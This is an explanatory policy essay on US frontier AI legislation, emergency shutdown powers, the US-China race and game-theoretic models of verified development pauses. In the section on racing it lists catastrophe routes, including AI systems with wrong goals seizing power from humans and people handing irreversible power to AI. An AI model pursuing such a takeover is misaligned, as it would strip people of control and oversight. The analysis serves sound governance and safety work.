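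The sponsors describe their aims more generally in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. They published this outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, and were still asking experts for advice on the text. A different measure with the same name, proposed by Senator Mark Warner, would have another government agency test AI models.

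MONITOR would control the release of models more than their development. A laboratory could build a system and use it internally while it waited for a licence, unless the regulator had other grounds to intervene. This matters in a race to automate AI research, because a system can speed up its developer's work before it is released.

The original FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the revision.

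None of the three bills would now override stronger state laws, but the original FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If Congress had cancelled the state laws immediately and given companies 18 months to prepare for the federal ones, the country could have had fewer rules for those 18 months than it has today.

### Passing a bill over a veto

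Democrats won control of both houses from January 2027 in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, four Republican senators would be enough to reach the 60 votes that most legislation needs in the Senate. Trump could still veto it. He signed the accord but opposes binding limits, and he has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". To override a veto, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat.

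Wiblin thinks some measures could win that many votes, such as whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and an ability to switch systems off. Congress could also put AI provisions in a bill that is hard for a president to veto, such as the annual defence bill, and it can question companies under oath without passing a law. He doubts that these routes would produce a rule strong enough to slow the race.

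States may act sooner. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the same elections, and Wiblin wants California to act as a stopgap. A state law can affect companies based far outside the state if they have to do business there. But four different state speed limits would be harder to operate than a single one, and a developer would have a reason to move its most sensitive work elsewhere.

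Public pressure might change the politics. A September poll reported in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. But Congress still had no consensus on what a final law should contain. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

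### Powers that wait for a threshold

Legislators can save time by passing laws before they are needed. A law might take effect when AI reaches a certain capability, or let an official act when a danger appears. It would not restrict companies until then, even if that took 20 years, and regulators would not have to start drafting rules if it happened next year.

Engineers have made the same argument about technical safety. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that powerful AI by 2030 is plausible. They therefore aim for an "anytime" approach, based on safeguards that developers can add quickly to existing systems. They also expect that automated research could leave very little calendar time to notice and fix problems, so clear evidence of a danger may come too late to start preparing for it.

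Officials would still have to recognise the threshold. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that governments should reassess their plans:

- AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks by themselves.
- AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

Both thresholds would be hard to use as legal triggers today. METR's estimates become unreliable at 16 hours, far short of a project of several weeks. Mostly only the laboratories can see how much of their research AI has automated, and a company may not want to reveal a figure that would help rivals or bring regulation. Sarma and colleagues recommend standard internal measurements, which companies could share through an industry or government agreement. A law with a capability threshold would need similar measurements, or outside evaluators with enough access to make their own.

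Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the embedded evaluators were among the delayed measures, the government would have the power to stop a dangerous model but might not learn of the danger in time. The auditors hired under the accord could help in the meantime if the law required them to report serious dangers to the government as well as to the company.

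An emergency power can also fail because its definitions are careless. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Department of Homeland Security only 90 days to write its rules. After a serious incident, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill might therefore not have covered the incident that prompted it.

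An emergency power also depends on the willingness of the official who holds it to use it. A Secretary of Commerce who answers to a president opposed to slowing AI may never issue an order. Automatic rules, such as a fixed waiting period after each major model, reduce this problem because they apply without a new decision.

### What a two-year timeline rules out

Suppose AI reaches the dangerous stage at the end of 2028, two years from now, and the SAFE AI Act becomes law in July 2027, which would be fast for Congress. The table shows how many of the remaining months each measure would have been in force. The last column repeats the calculation for a dangerous stage that begins at the end of 2031.

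| Measure | Whom it binds | Does it limit speed? | Months in force by end of 2028 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU fines, California's law and the RAISE Act | Large developers that do business there | No | 24 | 60 |
| White House accord | Six companies, by promise only | No | 24 | 60 |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency orders | Frontier developers | Yes, by stopping a dangerous model | 18 | 54 |
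| Illinois audits | Large developers | No | 12 | 48 |
| SAFE AI Act, most other measures | Frontier developers | Yes, by limiting growth in capability | 0 | 36 |
| A company's own pause | That company | Yes | As long as it chooses | As long as it chooses |

On the shorter timeline, the full SAFE AI Act would arrive too late. For its main provisions to be in use for a year before the end of 2028, they would have to be law already, or Congress would have to shorten the 18 months. It could do that by starting with the evaluators and leaving the more complicated standards until later. Illinois might complete only one round of audits.

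Emergency orders would keep most of their value if Congress passed them separately or early. A company pause would also remain possible, as would a waiting period, which needs little preparation beyond a definition of the models it covers. Funding government evaluators also makes sense even on a short timeline, because people have to learn how to examine these systems before they can enforce anything.

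If the two-year forecast is right, it is therefore too late for some rules, but that is a poor reason to give up on all of them. The incentive to cut corners remains on a shorter timeline, which only changes which rules can be ready in time.

A pause could lengthen the time available to make rules. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a new campaign to halt frontier development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. If a law needs 30 months and only 24 remain, a six-month pause closes the gap. But the pause has to be in place first, and the only quick ways to impose one are an agreement among the companies or an emergency order. Both would be easier to obtain if officials had prepared the terms in advance.

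Wiblin expects that a frightening accident may eventually create the support that is missing today. He recommends drafting good legislation now instead of starting in the weeks after such an accident. Most legislators would know little about AI, and an angry public might care more about punishing the companies than about getting a rule that works. A draft that nobody can pass in 2027 could then save months. However, an accident large enough to change so many votes might also be the catastrophe the rules were meant to prevent.

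Slow laws are still worth passing because the two-year forecast may be wrong. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that the dangerous stage will begin by the end of 2028 also thinks there is a 60% chance that it will begin later. If it does begin later, the main provisions of a law passed in mid-2027 would have time to work, and every month that Congress waited would shorten that time.

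## Would regulation hand the race to a rival?

Even if Congress passed a law in time, it would bind only developers subject to American law. If a less careful country were a few months behind, slowing the leader might let that country finish first, which could put the world in more danger than if there were no law. This objection is harder to dismiss than most because even people who take the danger of AI seriously can share it.

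An invented example shows when they would be right. Without a safety rule, American developers have a 90% chance of finishing first and, if they do, a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rival finishes first, the chance of a catastrophe is 50%. The overall risk without the rule is therefore 32%. The rule would lower the risk from American developers from 30% to 20%. If it also reduced their chance of finishing first to 50%, the overall risk would rise to 35%. If it reduced that chance only to 80%, the overall risk would fall to 26%. The rule reduces the overall risk as long as American developers' chance of finishing first stays above 60%.

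### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and he feared it could make totalitarian rule permanent. He therefore argued that the United States should get well ahead of China, partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall et al.). During the most dangerous months, the country could "cash in" part of its lead to do extra work on alignment, which means getting AI to act as its designers intend. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

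President Trump has made a simpler version of this argument, proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Aschenbrenner's plan needs a common rule for American companies, which Trump's plan leaves out. Without one, the companies could not use the national lead for safety, because they are also racing one another. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports preparing such a rule but delaying its use.

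Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, identifies three premises behind the case for removing safety rules: a lead lasts, regulation slows development a lot, and racing ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure. He rejects all three, but the evidence is stronger against some than others.

### Does a lead last?

Abiri's main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That figure comes from a 2025 Stanford report, and the gap has since looked wider on another scale. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Xiaomi's model is open-weight,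 meaning anyone can download and run it, so the comparison also roughly measures how far such models trail the best closed ones.

Neither gap can be converted directly into a lead in months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adopts the AI Futures Project's assumption that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that figure is a judgment rather than a measurement.

Abiri is probably right that a lead in ordinary AI products is short-lived, but a few months' lead may be enough to win a short race. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, development speeds up so much that a leader six months ahead would finish when a rival on the same path was less than a third of the way through. If the winner could then make its advantage permanent, the rival would never catch up.

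The winner probably could not do this. Spies might steal the advance. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligent opponent would struggle to overcome. But other analysts disagree, and nobody can test this in advance.

### How much speed does regulation cost?

Some rules slow developers very little. Abiri argues that clear rules can even speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, and he cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is reasonable evidence about audits or published safety plans, but it has little bearing on a speed limit, which is meant to slow developers down.

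Whether a small slowdown matters depends on how close the rival is. A rule that made developers 5% slower would add about a month to an 18-month takeoff. A leader six months ahead would keep most of that lead, but one only two weeks ahead would fall behind.

A leading country might be able to do more safety research without slowing down. Gan simulates a leading country and a foreign follower that both race, and estimates an 80% chance that one of them causes a catastrophe. If the leader raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, and takes the extra compute from serving customers, the chance falls to 57% and the leader stays just as far ahead. Its companies would lose sales, however, so the government might have to compensate them.

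Other rules would lengthen the lead, such as a law requiring laboratories to protect their research against theft. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's advances reach the follower gives the leader about three more months before the follower could catch up.

### Is it safer to arrive first?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a country's own interests, even if it is likely to win. They begin by granting most of what supporters of racing believe, including that the winner could dominate everyone else. They then list five ways in which the race could end in catastrophe:

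- AI systems with the wrong goals take power from humans.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to seize control of the world.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from finishing.
- Repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over so much power to AI that they can't take it back.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses the first still has to consider the others. On this view, racing makes them worse because it leaves less time for caution and for society to adapt.

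Supporters of racing usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But if racing is dangerous even for the winner, the payoffs for racing are too high.

When the payoffs from racing are lower, a country's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in Tan's example of two developers deciding whether to deploy. If racing alone were worth only 2.5, holding back would be better as long as the chance that the rival races was below 20%. If the danger reduced the payoff to 1.5 for racing alone and 0.5 when both race, holding back would be better as long as that chance was below 75%.

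Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race. They consider such certainty implausible and think a country can influence its rival through cooperation or deterrence. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and warn that American talk of a race might persuade it to try.

Supporters of racing have several replies:

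1. Even if racing is dangerous, a victory by the less careful side could be worse, as in the first example in this section.
2. Chinese companies may be only months behind, whether or not their government is trying to win, and it could change its mind.
3. Safety researchers may need more capable AI to study, or to help them, so a slower race could mean slower safety research.
4. Delay postpones the benefits of advanced AI.

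The first reply assumes that the leading country is more careful. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration is more careful, saying it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and that China might go to war rather than let the United States build such a monopoly.

The third reply is stronger, and it fits the AI Futures Project's view that time is most valuable late in the takeoff. If that view is right, a country should save its lead for that period, as Aschenbrenner proposed.

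### How a lead can buy time

The second reply overlooks how a follower keeps up. If it advances partly by copying the leader, slowing the leader also slows the follower.

In Gan's model, the follower does its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by copying. If the leader stops, there is less and less to copy as the gap narrows. When the follower's own research has a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is:

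T = ln(1 + u)/δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the speed of copying divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops.

In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan takes the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and infers that copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the follower kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months. If it also had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

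The table shows what the leader can achieve alone while the follower keeps racing. All the figures assume the leader's race would carry a 75% risk. The middle column also assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff, perhaps because the winner can protect itself and others. The last column instead assumes that the other country carries on after that point.

| Leader's policy | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Global risk if the follower continues |
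|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 80% | 99% |
| 25% of compute on safety, no loss of speed | 57% | 99% |
| 5% of compute on capability research, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk cap | 97% | 99% |

The risk cap and the rule on older models support the rival objection. Both make the leader's development safer but increase the global danger in the middle column. They slow the leader mainly at the end of the takeoff, so a reckless follower can catch up when AI is most dangerous. A government worried about foreign competition should therefore be wary of rules that slow the leader mainly at that stage.

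The 12-month pause does far better, but it uses up the whole lead. Twelve months is therefore the longest the leader can delay without falling behind, whereas in Gan's study of a domestic common rule, the 12-month limit on delay looks like a cautious compromise. A leader only three months ahead could delay for much less time.

In the table's last column, where the follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader finishes, no policy brings the risk below 86%. Racing doesn't help either, because finishing first doesn't protect anyone from the second country's mistakes. To lower the risk further, the countries would have to share safety research or agree to slow down together.

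### Restraint when the race is close

When two countries are almost level, neither has a lead it can give up, so each can slow down safely only if the other does too. A mutual pause can also last longer than a pause by the leader alone. If both countries stop capability research but continue safety research, and the first arrival ends the danger, Gan puts the global risk at 27% after a 12-month pause, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36 months. If the second country's development stays dangerous, however, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

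Each country would want to know that the other had really stopped. Gan describes the checks in Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for an agreement between the United States and China:

- Each country declares its compute.
- Inspectors count chips and audit data centres.
- Developers train models only in audited clusters of computers.
- Researchers make their work transparent.

Besides detecting a violation, a government has to judge whether it matters and respond before it is too late, as in nuclear arms control. If a follower could catch up in eight months and inspectors took seven to notice the violation, the leader would have one month left to restart.

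Inspections also carry security risks. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten security. An inspector who learns enough to check a training run might also learn how to copy it. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which chip inspectors could not track.

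Building such a system could take years. In Plan A, the countries reach agreement in 2029 and pause in 2035. Those dates come from a scenario, not an engineering estimate, but the history of arms control gives little reason to expect quick progress. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to go from the first talks on the START nuclear treaty to signing it in 1991. If takeoff began in 2028, an agreement would probably have to start with simple checks, such as declarations and inspections of the largest data centres.

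### Why a pause becomes harder to verify

During a pause, each country's AI stays at the same level while the country's stock of chips keeps growing. A secret project that began later in the pause would therefore have more compute and progress faster. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. Two years of compliance therefore roughly halves the time to respond, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

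Gan uses a game with two governments to calculate how much monitoring they would need to deter cheating. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but 1 if the other catches it in time and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because a 32% chance of 1 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average about 2.5.

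At the 32% threshold, cheating has no expected gain, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two-thirds of the time. Raising the chance of timely detection to 90% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the amount either government would be willing to pay for in this example.

As response time shrinks, inspectors have to find cheating faster, and monitoring costs more. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. The table shows how that limit changes.

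| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot begin |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| A full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
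| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot begin |

A shorter takeoff therefore barely affects the agreement once it exists, and growth in compute matters much more. If the countries also agreed to stop adding AI chips, the follower's catch-up time in this model would stay constant during the pause. That would be a large concession, since both countries also want chips for ordinary uses.

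The last row shows the greatest difficulty, which is that mutual restraint is most necessary when the race is close, but cheating also gives an advantage fastest then. If the countries are exactly level, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is useless. In the example, such an agreement could last about 12 months if a cheater needed a year's worth of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, but it could not begin if six months' worth were enough. Halving the monitoring cost would allow an agreement to begin between countries with equal compute and a six-month gap, so cheaper monitoring matters most to close rivals.

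These dates depend on invented payoffs, so they shouldn't guide a treaty directly. They also depend on the assumption that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause gets ahead for a while, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes the takeoff first. If only the final arrival matters, the follower gains nothing from that kind of cheating, and the agreement could be more stable than the table suggests.

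The threat to restart must also be credible. A government that thought a resumed race carried an 80% risk might prefer to let the other country cheat. When Gan puts the takeoff scenario's risks into the game, the agreement can work only between about months 6 and 10. By month 6, safety research has made a resumed race survivable enough for the threat to be credible. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but both countries gain so little from the pause that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. A five-year pause like Plan A's would therefore need much cheaper monitoring or some other reason for both countries to stay in the agreement.

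### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and to hold regular talks on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, The Straits Times reports.

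The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported a more general statement by Xi that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Both accounts appear in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety, but this needs confirmation from either government.

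None of the reported commitments limits the speed of AI development or allows inspectors into data centres, but they may still help. A warning channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and officials who have compared testing methods would find it easier to agree on what inspectors should measure. The military commitment addresses the risk of war more than the race to build better models.

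The United States is trying to protect its lead. On 16 November it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might be sold to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

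By slowing China's research, chip controls would give the United States more time to pause alone or to respond if China broke an agreement. But they may make China less willing to admit inspectors, and a country that expects to stay behind has less to gain from a freeze on AI development. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, with the chips going only to data centres that inspectors can visit.
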